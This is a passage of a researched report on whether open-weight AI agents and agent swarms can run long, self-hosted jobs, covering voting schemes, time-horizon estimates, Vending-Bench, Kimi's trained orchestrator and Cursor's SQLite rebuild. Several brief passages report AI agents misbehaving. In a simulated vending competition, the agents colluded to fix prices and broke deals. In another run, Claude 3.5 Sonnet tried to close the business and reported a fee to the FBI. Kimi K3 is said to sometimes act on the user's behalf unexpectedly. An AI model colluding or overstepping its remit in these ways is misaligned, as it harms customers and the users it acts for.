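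A common measure of this loss is the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight votes are worth 2.6 at ρ = 0.3, and *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that a thousand are worth about ten at ρ = 0.1. *Odds Law* also proves that voting still converges on the truth if shared errors don't push the probability of the right answer below one half at any step. That condition apparently held throughout the Hanoi run and failed in Checkers Jumping.

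Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that one form of rewording, giving each voter a different solving strategy, did not bring the expected gain in a mathematics competition.

The evidence on mixing models is divided. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) claims that voting among five different models, each with a 5% error rate, can cut the error rate to 0.11%, but the calculation assumes independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, and that more accurate models agreed more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%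 of the questions. However, Pushkin and Abbé found that different models made mistakes on largely different moves in Checkers Jumping. Mixing models may therefore help more with slips in execution than with gaps in knowledge, since every model can choose the same plausible wrong answer to a legal question. Mixing models also requires keeping several sets of weights in memory.

### Tasks that arrive in one piece

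MAKER's agents did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle or where each step began and ended. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) calls this unrealistic for real work, where steps have irregular boundaries that the agents must infer. Meyerson and colleagues say that they supplied the strategy to test execution separately from insight, and that it is the one models most often suggest when asked. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it depends on the puzzle being famous.

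They also made a first attempt at letting agents divide the task themselves. Some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and others vote on the proposals. The system keeps splitting until the parts are simple enough or it reaches a depth limit, then solves them and votes on each combined answer. With gpt-4.1-mini in every role and enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. Multiplication is a favorable test, since models have seen the standard method many times and every intermediate result is exact.

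*EffGen* (2026) applies a similar idea to general tasks by having a small local model list its own subtasks and note which depend on which. This shows that a self-hosted model can divide up the work, but voting can't weed out a poor division the way it can a wrong disk move, because two good plans rarely match word for word. Agents have to judge which plan is better, and they may share a blind spot about that too. Moonshot has taken a different approach to the same problem by training Kimi specifically to direct others. Meyerson and colleagues hope that most tasks can be usefully divided into small steps, because every computation consists of simple processor operations, but a language model may not be able to find such a division.

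### Buying reliability with cheap copies

For a self-hosted swarm, MAKER shows that voting among cheap copies of a modest model can make up for the model's unreliability when the work splits into small steps with exact answers. Every prompt stated the goal, but no agent had to track progress toward it. The harness stored the position, passed it on and counted the votes, so an operator could pause the run for a week and resume from the last accepted move.

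Most of the invoice job would not fit this scheme, because two correct repairs of the date function may have almost no code in common. The program's tests are more useful there than a vote. If an agent repairs the function correctly in one attempt out of ten, 30 independent attempts will include a correct repair about 96% of the time, and good tests can identify it. A vote would probably fail, because the right answer wins only if it is the most common one. Tests can also catch a mistake that every copy makes, if they cover it.

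By the rule given earlier, gpt-oss-20b needs about 10 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a consumer graphics card. But speed would be a serious problem at the scale of the Hanoi run. The votes on one move can run in parallel, but the next move has to wait for the result. At 100 tokens per second for each agent, the model's average answer of 1,104 tokens takes 11 seconds, so a million moves in sequence take at least 134 days.

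## How far open-weight models get on long jobs

In the Hanoi run, the harness kept track of the job, and each model call only had to choose one move. An agent working alone on an ordinary task has to keep track of much more itself, including what it has tried, what it is waiting for and whether it is getting closer to the goal.

Developers often advertise how long their models can keep working. Moonshot claims that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from 2026, can work on a program for over twelve hours and make more than 4,000 tool calls (The Decoder, *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6*). The company had claimed only 200 to 300 sequential calls for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*).

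### Running for a long time without getting further

These figures measure how long a run can last but not how often one completes the job. GLM-4.6, for example, made 32 further tool calls in its failed GitHub task and never wrote the one file it needed.

In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with 24 hours and one GPU for each paper. A simple agent running on GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 22.6 out of 100 and cost $4.90 per paper. A second agent, also on GLM-5 but built to go through more rounds of work, cost eleven times as much, at $54.90 per paper, and scored no better, at 22.4. With Google's closed model Gemini-3-Flash, the extra rounds raised the score by 1.3 points.

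Independent evidence on Kimi K2.6 also suggests that being able to work for hours is not enough. Artificial Analysis scores a private test of long office tasks with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to turn wins and losses into a single number. K2.6's successor, Kimi K3, scored 1,547, which was 732 points above K2.6 and behind only the closed model Claude Fable 5, according to a post by Willison (2026). On the usual Elo scale, a 732-point gap means the higher-rated side wins about 98% of the time. K2.6 may well be able to program for twelve hours, as Moonshot claims, but its work on these tasks was far worse than K3's.

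The security company Irregular found a similar improvement from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3, both open-weight models. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 kept track of a long task through repeated setbacks, whereas GLM-5.2 often finished the early stages and then got no further. On the hardest set of tasks, K3 made progress but completed none.

### Measuring length by difficulty

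METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is closer to what an operator needs to know. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

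The human time stands for the task's difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, or it may run all day and fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes jobs that people could easily split up. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a swarm that answers a thousand unrelated questions overnight has not shown that it can do a long task in this sense.

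METR has measured few open-weight models. It added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models in June, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. It had added no others by its May 2026 update. The mid-2025 DeepSeek models were comparable to leading models from late 2024, according to PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary of METR's findings.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* puts Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon at 58 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The commenter gives no margin of error, but it is probably large. The nonprofit METR called its own confidence intervals very wide in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest.

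The two figures for Kimi are enough to reconstruct its curve. METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, and for these values it comes out close to

chance of success ≈ 1 / (1 + t / 58)

where t is the task length in minutes. At 15 minutes this gives 79%, and at eight hours about 11%. To succeed 99% of the time, the model would need tasks of about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so the last figure is only an extrapolation. But it shows how misleading the 50% horizon can be for an operator who wants to leave a machine alone. An agent that finishes hour-long tasks half the time still fails at one in five tasks of 15 minutes.

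Repeated attempts at a task help less than they would if the outcomes were independent. *louismegatron's Shortform* argues from METR's older data that Chinese models could match the leading closed ones by running each task twice, and would still be cheaper. With independent outcomes, a model that succeeds 50% of the time would succeed at least once in two attempts 75% of the time. However, METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If its chance on the inconsistent third is one half, a second attempt raises overall success from 50% to 58%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%.

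### How far open models trail closed ones

Since nobody seems to have measured the time horizon of a 2026 open-weight model directly, the best available estimate combines the horizon of closed models with the lag behind them. Estimates of the lag differ by a factor of two or more:

| Source of the estimate | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 4 months | overall capability |
| Mozilla | 4.4 months | time horizons |
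| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | cyber tasks |
| *How far behind are open models* | 4 to 6 months | public benchmarks |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 to 10 months | private benchmarks |

Mozilla's figure looks the most relevant because it uses METR's data. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla also estimates that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. At those rates, open models would soon catch up. But METR's published list contains no open-weight model later than Kimi K2 Thinking, so Mozilla presumably fitted its trend to models from 2025 and extrapolated.

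The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap may be different for other long jobs.

*How far behind are open models*, by the team behind the WeirdML test of unusual machine-learning problems, covers 17 benchmarks. The team measured how long open models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it. The lag was roughly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, likely because developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. The team also found that the gap had grown since DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025,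 whereas the institute found that it had shrunk. Both may be right, because the team's analysis appears to predate Kimi K3 and the two groups used different tasks.

Part of the longer lag on private benchmarks may come from poor hosting. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through third-party services that promise not to store data, and some of those services run the models badly. On the original Vending-Bench, a business simulation, Kimi K2 Thinking earned more through Moonshot's own service than through another company's, according to Aigazine's *Kimi K2 model takes lead on VendingBench as top opensource performer*. An operator who self-hosts could also run the model badly. Comparing the server's answers with those from the developer's service before a long run could help reveal the problem.

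All these estimates concern the best open models, which need a large server. Models that fit on one GPU lag further behind. Mozilla puts their gap at 23 index points without converting it to months, though Tom's Hardware notes that it must be longer than four months. In a comment under the LessWrong post, a programmer who uses both Claude Opus 4.6 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 says he has to supervise the smaller model closely. He considers this an advantage when he wants to understand the code, but it would be a serious drawback in an agent meant to run for days.

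In November 2026 METR published new measurements, using much longer tasks than before, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that the best closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and the best open model is 4 months behind, its 50% horizon would be about 19 hours. A lag of 10 months would make it about 6 hours. This rough calculation suggests that a good open-weight agent in late 2026 has some chance of completing a well-defined software task that would take a skilled person one or two working days.

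### Less tidy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, whereas most real work has neither. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's agents did on real tasks from its researchers. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Models of this generation complete about 50% of METR's tasks that would take a person a full week.

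Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success the comparable lengths are about 9 minutes for Google's internal work and 16 for OpenAI's, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long. Some of this difference arises because METR times people who have never seen the project, and a specialist who knows it might finish up to ten times faster. The same work can therefore count as a ten-hour task for METR and a one-hour task inside a company. But a factor of ten would not explain the whole difference.

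OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate for open-weight models. In March 2026, seven months earlier, its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. An open-weight model that trails by seven months would do about that well on similar work, and probably no better, because OpenAI's agents work in a setting the company built around them. An open-weight agent's 50% horizon is therefore likely to be under two hours on the kind of job a person would give to a colleague.

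The type of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for OpenAI's serving software. In new tests, METR had models design evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These were mostly closed models, and stronger than any that an operator can download. A self-hosted swarm with a broad goal would regularly have to make the kind of judgements that designing an evaluation requires.

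### A simulated year of selling snacks

Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can pursue one goal through a very long series of decisions. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers and negotiates with them by message, orders stock, sets prices, pays a daily fee and handles refunds. Some suppliers cheat, and deliveries can arrive late or not at all. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

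A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary from spring 2026. The agent's context window holds 69,000 tokens, and the harness trims old messages when it is full. The output alone would fill the window roughly 870 to 1,450 times. The agent has to rely on its own notes and reminders to remember an order from last month.

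The summary lists average final balances of $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $6,144 for GPT-5.4, $5,634 for the open-weight GLM-5.1 and $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. Writing 60 to 100 million tokens would take six to ten days at 118 tokens per second, the speed vLLM measured for a single request to Kimi K3. So an open-weight model can, at least on average, keep a simple business going through about a week of continuous writing. This is better evidence of persistence than twelve hours of programming, because the score shows that the agent's decisions were still reasonably good.

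Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, eleven times GLM-5.1's result. The models' shortfall seems to come more from poor business sense than from losing track of the task. *Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026) reports, for example, that GPT-5.1 paid dishonest suppliers before receiving the goods and bought soda cans at far too high a price.

Earlier models failed in more basic ways. In Andon Labs' 2025 paper on the original Vending-Bench, agents forgot orders they had placed or treated goods as delivered because the delivery date had come. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that its products had arrived. When it could not stock them, it concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it, although the business still had money. The simulation had no way to close the business and kept charging the $2 daily fee, which the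 agent reported to the FBI as a crime. Such collapses did not cluster around the time the context window filled up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

In August 2026 Andon Labs had Kimi K3 compete with two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with each running its own simulated vending machine on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The agents could email each other and tried to fix prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum it had proposed. Competition affected every model's income, so these balances are weak evidence of how K3 would do alone.

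### What an agent can remember

An agent that works beyond its context window depends on text stored elsewhere, and each way of storing it loses something different. Trimming, as in Vending-Bench 2, deletes the oldest messages. Compaction loses whatever the summary omits. In the invoice job, the summary might omit two failed repairs, which the worker then tries again.

Notes preserve the exact wording of whatever the agent writes down, but it has to choose what to write before it knows what it will need. Files can easily hold everything, including complete test logs, but the agent has to know that a file exists and decide to open it, and whatever it reads takes up space in the window again. All these methods can also preserve mistakes. If the agent notes that an order has arrived when it hasn't, the error remains after every later trim and summary, and nothing left in the window contradicts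 it.

Chen and colleagues measured how much stored files matter. Their system, AiScientist, has an orchestrator and several specialists that run on either GLM-5 or Gemini-3-Flash. The agents write plans, code, experiment results and diagnoses of failures to a shared folder. They can add to the logs but not overwrite them, and the system keeps old versions of plans and reports. Each agent starts with a short index of the folder and opens the files it needs, while the orchestrator works mainly from brief summaries.

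The researchers then removed this shared record. On a set of machine-learning competitions, the share of attempts good enough for a medal fell from 81.8% to 50%. On the paper-reproduction test, the score fell by 6.4 points. The agents could still produce a first version that ran, and most of the damage appeared in later rounds, when they had to improve on earlier work. The experiment tested a team working without detailed records, which is broader than a single agent losing details through compaction. But the cause is probably similar, since in both cases an agent has to continue from a short account of earlier work without the details.

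With the record in place, the system worked without human help for 23 hours on a competition to detect insulting comments, running 74 rounds of experiments. Only 18 rounds improved on the best result so far, but together they raised the score from 0.903 to 0.982, where 1 is perfect. The competition gave a score after every round, so the agents could always tell which version to keep.

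## Kimi's agent swarm: one model trained to direct many workers

Engineers designed AiScientist's team of specialists by hand. Moonshot AI instead trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to act as an orchestrator, deciding how many workers a job needs and what each should do. It released the model in January 2026 with a mode called Agent Swarm. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, includes no other commercial system whose developer openly describes training the orchestrator this way. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

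### Training the orchestrator and freezing the workers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and receives a score for each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average. Moonshot calls its version *parallel-agent reinforcement learning* and explains it in the Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

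The orchestrator can search the web, open pages and run code. It also has one tool that creates a worker from a name and a written description of its role, and another that sends a task to an existing worker. It can start many workers at once. Each worker has its own context and returns a single message when it finishes, so the orchestrator doesn't have to read the hundreds of pages its workers have read.

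Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The workers run on fixed copies of the model saved earlier in training, and Moonshot treats their replies as outside information, like the text of a web page. One reason for not training the workers is that a final score doesn't show which of them deserves credit. If the date worker in the invoice job succeeded and the rounding worker failed, training both on the final result would also discourage what the date worker did right. The other reason is that an orchestrator has trouble learning to direct workers whose abilities keep changing. To save computing power, Moonshot began with small workers and later switched to larger ones.

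The practice tasks included searching many independent sources, analyzing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. They were too big for one agent to finish within its step limit, but the prompts contained no instruction for the orchestrator to delegate.

### Serial collapse and a reward that changes

Even so, an orchestrator in training often ends up doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. Suppose it solves 60% of tasks alone but only 40% when it delegates, because it still writes poor instructions. If training rewards only correct answers, it will delegate less and less and never get the practice that might have raised the 40% to 80%.

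Moonshot therefore added two temporary bonuses to the reward:

reward = λ₁ × (bonus for creating workers) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks that workers finish) + (quality of the final result)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the bonuses count. In the example, a bonus worth 0.3 would raise the average reward for delegating from 0.4 to 0.7, above the 0.6 for working alone. But an orchestrator could collect this bonus by creating workers with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls *spurious parallelism*. The second bonus is meant to prevent this by rewarding only finished subtasks, though a pointless subtask may be easy to finish. Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero, so by the end of training only the quality of the result counts.

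### Counting time along the slowest path

The orchestrator also has a limited number of steps, and Moonshot counts them in a way that favours useful delegation. When several workers run at once, only the slowest one counts:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three workers, which need 8, 10 and 30 steps, and then one step to write the answer. This takes 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 critical steps, although the agents take 50 steps in total. Splitting the longest subtask into two halves of 15 steps would reduce the critical steps to 17. Splitting the 8-step subtask instead would leave the count at 32, because the orchestrator would still have to wait for the 30-step worker.

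Moonshot's graphs show accuracy and the number of simultaneous workers rising together during training. However, its benchmark results do not include an untrained orchestrator with the same two tools, so it is unclear how much of the swarm's performance comes from this training and how much from having workers.

### A hundred niches, and a job that can't be split

In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, the swarm's task is to find the three leading YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. According to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the orchestrator first researches and defines the niches, then creates workers to search them in parallel. It combines their findings into a table of channel names, subscriber counts and descriptions. The page's main text lists 300 workers, but a caption lists 100, which is also the number The Decoder reported for the same task with K2.5. Moonshot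 doesn't report how many of the 300 entries in the table were correct.

This task suits a swarm because no niche depends on another. If each of 100 workers takes 15 steps with 99% accuracy per step, and any error spoils only that worker's niche, about 86 niches will be correct. A chain of 1,500 dependent steps at the same accuracy would almost never succeed. The orchestrator needs to define the niches properly, since overlapping or badly chosen ones would affect the whole table.

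In another demonstration, K2.5 received 32 videos showing a full playthrough of a computer game, about 24 hours in all, and had to build a web page with a timeline. It first gave each video to a separate worker. It then read their notes, chose the best moments and started nine more workers to cut clips. In its reasoning, the orchestrator mentions a file of instructions to use parallel workers for large videos, so this example is poor evidence that it had learned when to delegate.

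Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, also did a job that would be much harder to divide. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes a 13-hour run in which the model sped up an old program for matching financial trades. The model tried 12 optimization strategies, made over 1,000 tool calls and changed more than 4,000 lines of code. A swarm might have shortened each round by testing several ideas at once, but the rounds would still have had to happen in order because each change affects where the next bottleneck appears.

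Moonshot's longest reported runs of K2.6 also seem to involve single agents. One agent monitored the company's systems and responded to incidents for five days. Agent Swarm is built for one request at a time, and Moonshot tells users on its help page to switch to a single agent for follow-up work. None of this shows that a Kimi swarm could stay coordinated for days.

### One agent against a swarm

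Moonshot reports that the swarm beat a single K2.5 agent on all three benchmarks tested. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts into a table, it rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. On a private set of large search, download, reading and writing tasks, it rose from 41.6% to 58.3%.

Most of the gain on BrowseComp disappears if the single agent can deal with a full context window. The agent that scored 60.6% simply failed when its window filled up. Under a second rule, which discarded the agent's history at that point and let it go on, it scored 74.9%. The swarm's advantage over this agent was 3.5 points instead of 17.8. The single agent on WideSearch also had no way to handle a full window, so some of the swarm's gain there may have the same cause. (The help page gives much lower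 BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for one agent and 33.3% for the swarm, without stating the conditions.)

On BrowseComp, a single agent running on the next Kimi model has each time beaten the previous model's swarm:

| Model | Released | Single agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 91.2% | not reported |

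With its full million-token window and no context management, K3 still scored 90.4%, according to Moonshot's launch post. A larger window and a better model can therefore do some of what the swarm was for. The post does not describe any new training for orchestration. It includes one example in which more than 20 simultaneous workers analysed 391 gravitational-wave events. Moonshot also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and that its output can become unstable if the harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning.

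The swarm's clearest benefit is speed. On WideSearch it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with the largest gain at the highest target. The speedup is far smaller than the number of workers because the orchestrator has to plan, wait for the slowest worker and combine the results. A self-hosted swarm would probably gain less, because workers on a small server slow each other down. Counting critical steps misses this slowdown, since it assumes that a step takes equally long however many workers are running. The swarm also does more work in total. According to Moonshot's help page, a swarm task costs several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

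Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, gives the swarm's maximum size as 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls. K2.6 raised this to 300 workers and 4,000 coordinated steps. At these limits, the average per worker falls from 15 steps to about 13, so K2.6's swarm has more workers but doesn't give each one a longer job. These are also Moonshot's own figures, and they don't show how often such large runs succeed.

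### An independent test of the orchestrator

Moonshot offered K2.5's weights for download but first released Agent Swarm as a hosted service for paying users. Anyone self-hosting the model therefore needs their own harness, although the technical report includes definitions of the two delegation tools and a prompt for the orchestrator.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested K2.5 outside Moonshot's system, on a benchmark of 400 problems of eight kinds. Every orchestrator chose its workers from the same pool of small models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer by itself, and the harness hid part of the task from it. Serial collapse was therefore impossible, and differences in the scores came mainly from how well each model directed its workers.

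| Orchestrator | Weights | Average of eight tasks | Wide search | Batch download | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 50.5 | 38.7 | 87.8 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 43.5 | 31.7 | 61.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open | 40.6 | 35.2 | 67.1 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 40.4 | 30.4 | 79.5 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | open | 40.3 | 29.3 | 71.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 32.8 | 12.1 | 36.5 | 8.3 |
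| Qwen3-30B | open | 25.2 | 11.3 | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| None (GPT-5-mini alone) | closed | 24.4 | 6.3 | 45.7 | 2.1 |

K2.5 came second to GPT-5.4 in finding the causes of software failures and in the treasure hunt, where agents with two different roles explore an unknown map. But it did badly at wide search and batch downloading, although Moonshot had trained it on both kinds of task. In batch downloading, its team scored lower than GPT-5-mini working alone.

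These results are compatible with Moonshot's, because K2.5 had learned to direct copies of itself with its own tools, and here it had to direct unfamiliar models without any tools. They suggest that how well it orchestrates depends heavily on the harness and the workers. A self-hoster should probably stay close to Moonshot's set-up and use Kimi for the workers too.

K2.5 also ran more workers at once than any other model, but several models that ran fewer saved as much time or more. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Moonshot's training may partly explain why K2.5 runs so many, since its bonuses reward parallel work early on and the critical-step count hardly penalizes unnecessary workers.

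As a group, the models were weakest at combining the workers' results and better at dividing up a task and handing out the parts, according to scores from a language-model judge. This is a serious limitation for work that lasts days, because the orchestrator would have to combine results repeatedly, and an error in one combination could carry over into the next plan. Better training on this step would probably help more than raising the limit from 300 workers to 1,000.

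### Cursor's planners and workers rebuild SQLite

Cursor, which sells AI programming tools, tested a different division of labour on a much larger job. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how Cursor's agents rebuilt the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor then checked the result with a test suite the agents did not know about, which contained millions of database queries.

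Planners split the goal into smaller tasks, and split those again where necessary. Workers wrote all the code and did no planning. In some runs one model filled both roles, and in others a strong closed model planned while Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 wrote the code.

| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
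| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 |

After four hours the runs scored between 73% and 85%, and every configuration eventually reached 100%. With Opus 4.8 as planner, replacing the Opus workers with Composer cut the total cost by about three quarters. The Composer workers cost $411, compared with $9,373 for GPT-5.5's workers. Planning made up about two thirds of the cost of the run with Opus and Composer, although the planner wrote few of the tokens. Fable 5 used fewer tokens than Opus to plan, but its workers needed so many more that the run cost $895 more.

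Cursor ran the same job on an older version of its swarm, which scored between 11% and 77% after four hours. One problem was that two planners, unaware of each other's plans, would decide to build the same component, and their workers would then write incompatible versions of it. When the older swarm ran with Grok 4.5, the project ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. The agents saved 68,000 sets of changes in two hours, and their edits conflicted more than 70,000 times. A single file accounted for 7,771 of these conflicts, involving 1,173 agents.

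The new swarm, also running on Grok 4.5, had fewer than 1,000 conflicts. Planners now recorded decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision had to link to it. A neutral agent resolved conflicting edits. The agents also kept a short guide to surprising findings, which every new agent received at the start. With Opus and Composer, the finished program shrank from 19,013 lines to 4,645, while its score rose from 97% to 100%. Cursor achieved this by changing the harness, not the models, and a self-hoster could do much the same.

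### Planning or execution

Cursor concludes that only a few parts of a large job need a top model, mainly breaking it into tasks and making the key design decisions. Its comparison supports the view that carrying out well-defined tasks doesn't need one, since the cheaper Composer could replace Opus as the worker without lowering the final score. But the comparison doesn't show that planning needs a top model, because Cursor did not report a run with Composer as planner. Such a run might also have reached 100%, since the manual specified the program in unusual detail and the models had probably learned a good deal about SQLite in training.

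*SwarmBench* provides some of the missing evidence. Gao and colleagues kept the same pool of workers and changed the orchestrator. Replacing K2.5 with GPT-5.4 raised the average score from 32.8 to 50.5. Together, the two tests suggest that cheaper models struggle more with directing work than with carrying out clearly specified parts of it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues attributed a large share of failures to planning, broadly defined.

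Cursor's founder, Michael Truell, says that Composer 2.5 is based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. But Cursor has adapted it for its own product, and The Decoder puts the cheap model's benchmark scores at the level of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The SQLite runs therefore show what open weights can do after a company has improved them, but they can't show how the downloadable K2.5 would have done.

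Every planner in these runs was also a closed model. An operator could copy the arrangement by renting a closed planner and hosting the workers himself, but the planner's developer would see the goal and could refuse to help. A fully self-hosted version would need an open-weight planner. K3 is an obvious candidate, but neither Cursor's runs nor *SwarmBench* included it.

### DeepSeek's prototype

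DeepSeek has also presented an experimental orchestrator, which it calls a "super-agent". According to iXBT's *DeepSeek представила архитектуру ИИ-суперагента*, the system splits up a job, assigns the parts to parallel agents and monitors them. DeepSeek estimates that a person can supervise only three to five agent sessions at once, and wants the orchestrator to remove that limit.

The reported gain comes from a single task, which the prototype finished in under 16 minutes and the usual method in over 29. DeepSeek gave few details about the task or how it judged quality, and it describes the open prototype as early research.

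Unlike Agent Swarm, the prototype is also meant to start work without a new request. For example, if someone reports a bug in a group chat, the prototype may reproduce it and prepare a fix for a person to review. The operator would not have to assign each job, but would still set the general purpose and decide whether to accept the fix.

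## When a team of agents beats one agent

Kimi's swarm lost most of its lead on BrowseComp once the single agent could continue past a full context window. A fair test of a team therefore has to give the single agent comparable resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to do this for 260 combinations of model, task and team structure in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025).

### Five structures and one budget

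Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with up to four agents in the main tests. In an *independent* team, each agent works alone and the harness joins the answers without comparing them. A *centralized* team has an orchestrator that checks the workers' results and combines them. A *decentralized* team has no leader, and its agents debate in rounds until they agree. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator but also lets its workers message each other.

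All the teams used the same prompts and tools as the single agent, and about the same total amount of reasoning, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. Each agent in a team of four therefore had about 1,200 tokens, while the single agent had all 4,800 and could take more turns.

The token budgets were probably not fully matched. Centralized teams succeeded about as often as the single agent (46.3% against 46.6%) but had a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens in total. Perhaps the limit covered reasoning but not messages. The extra tokens would have favoured the teams, so they are unlikely to explain the teams' losses.

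### Financial analysis gains and crafting loses

The results varied enormously by task. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | +6% | −11% |
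| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

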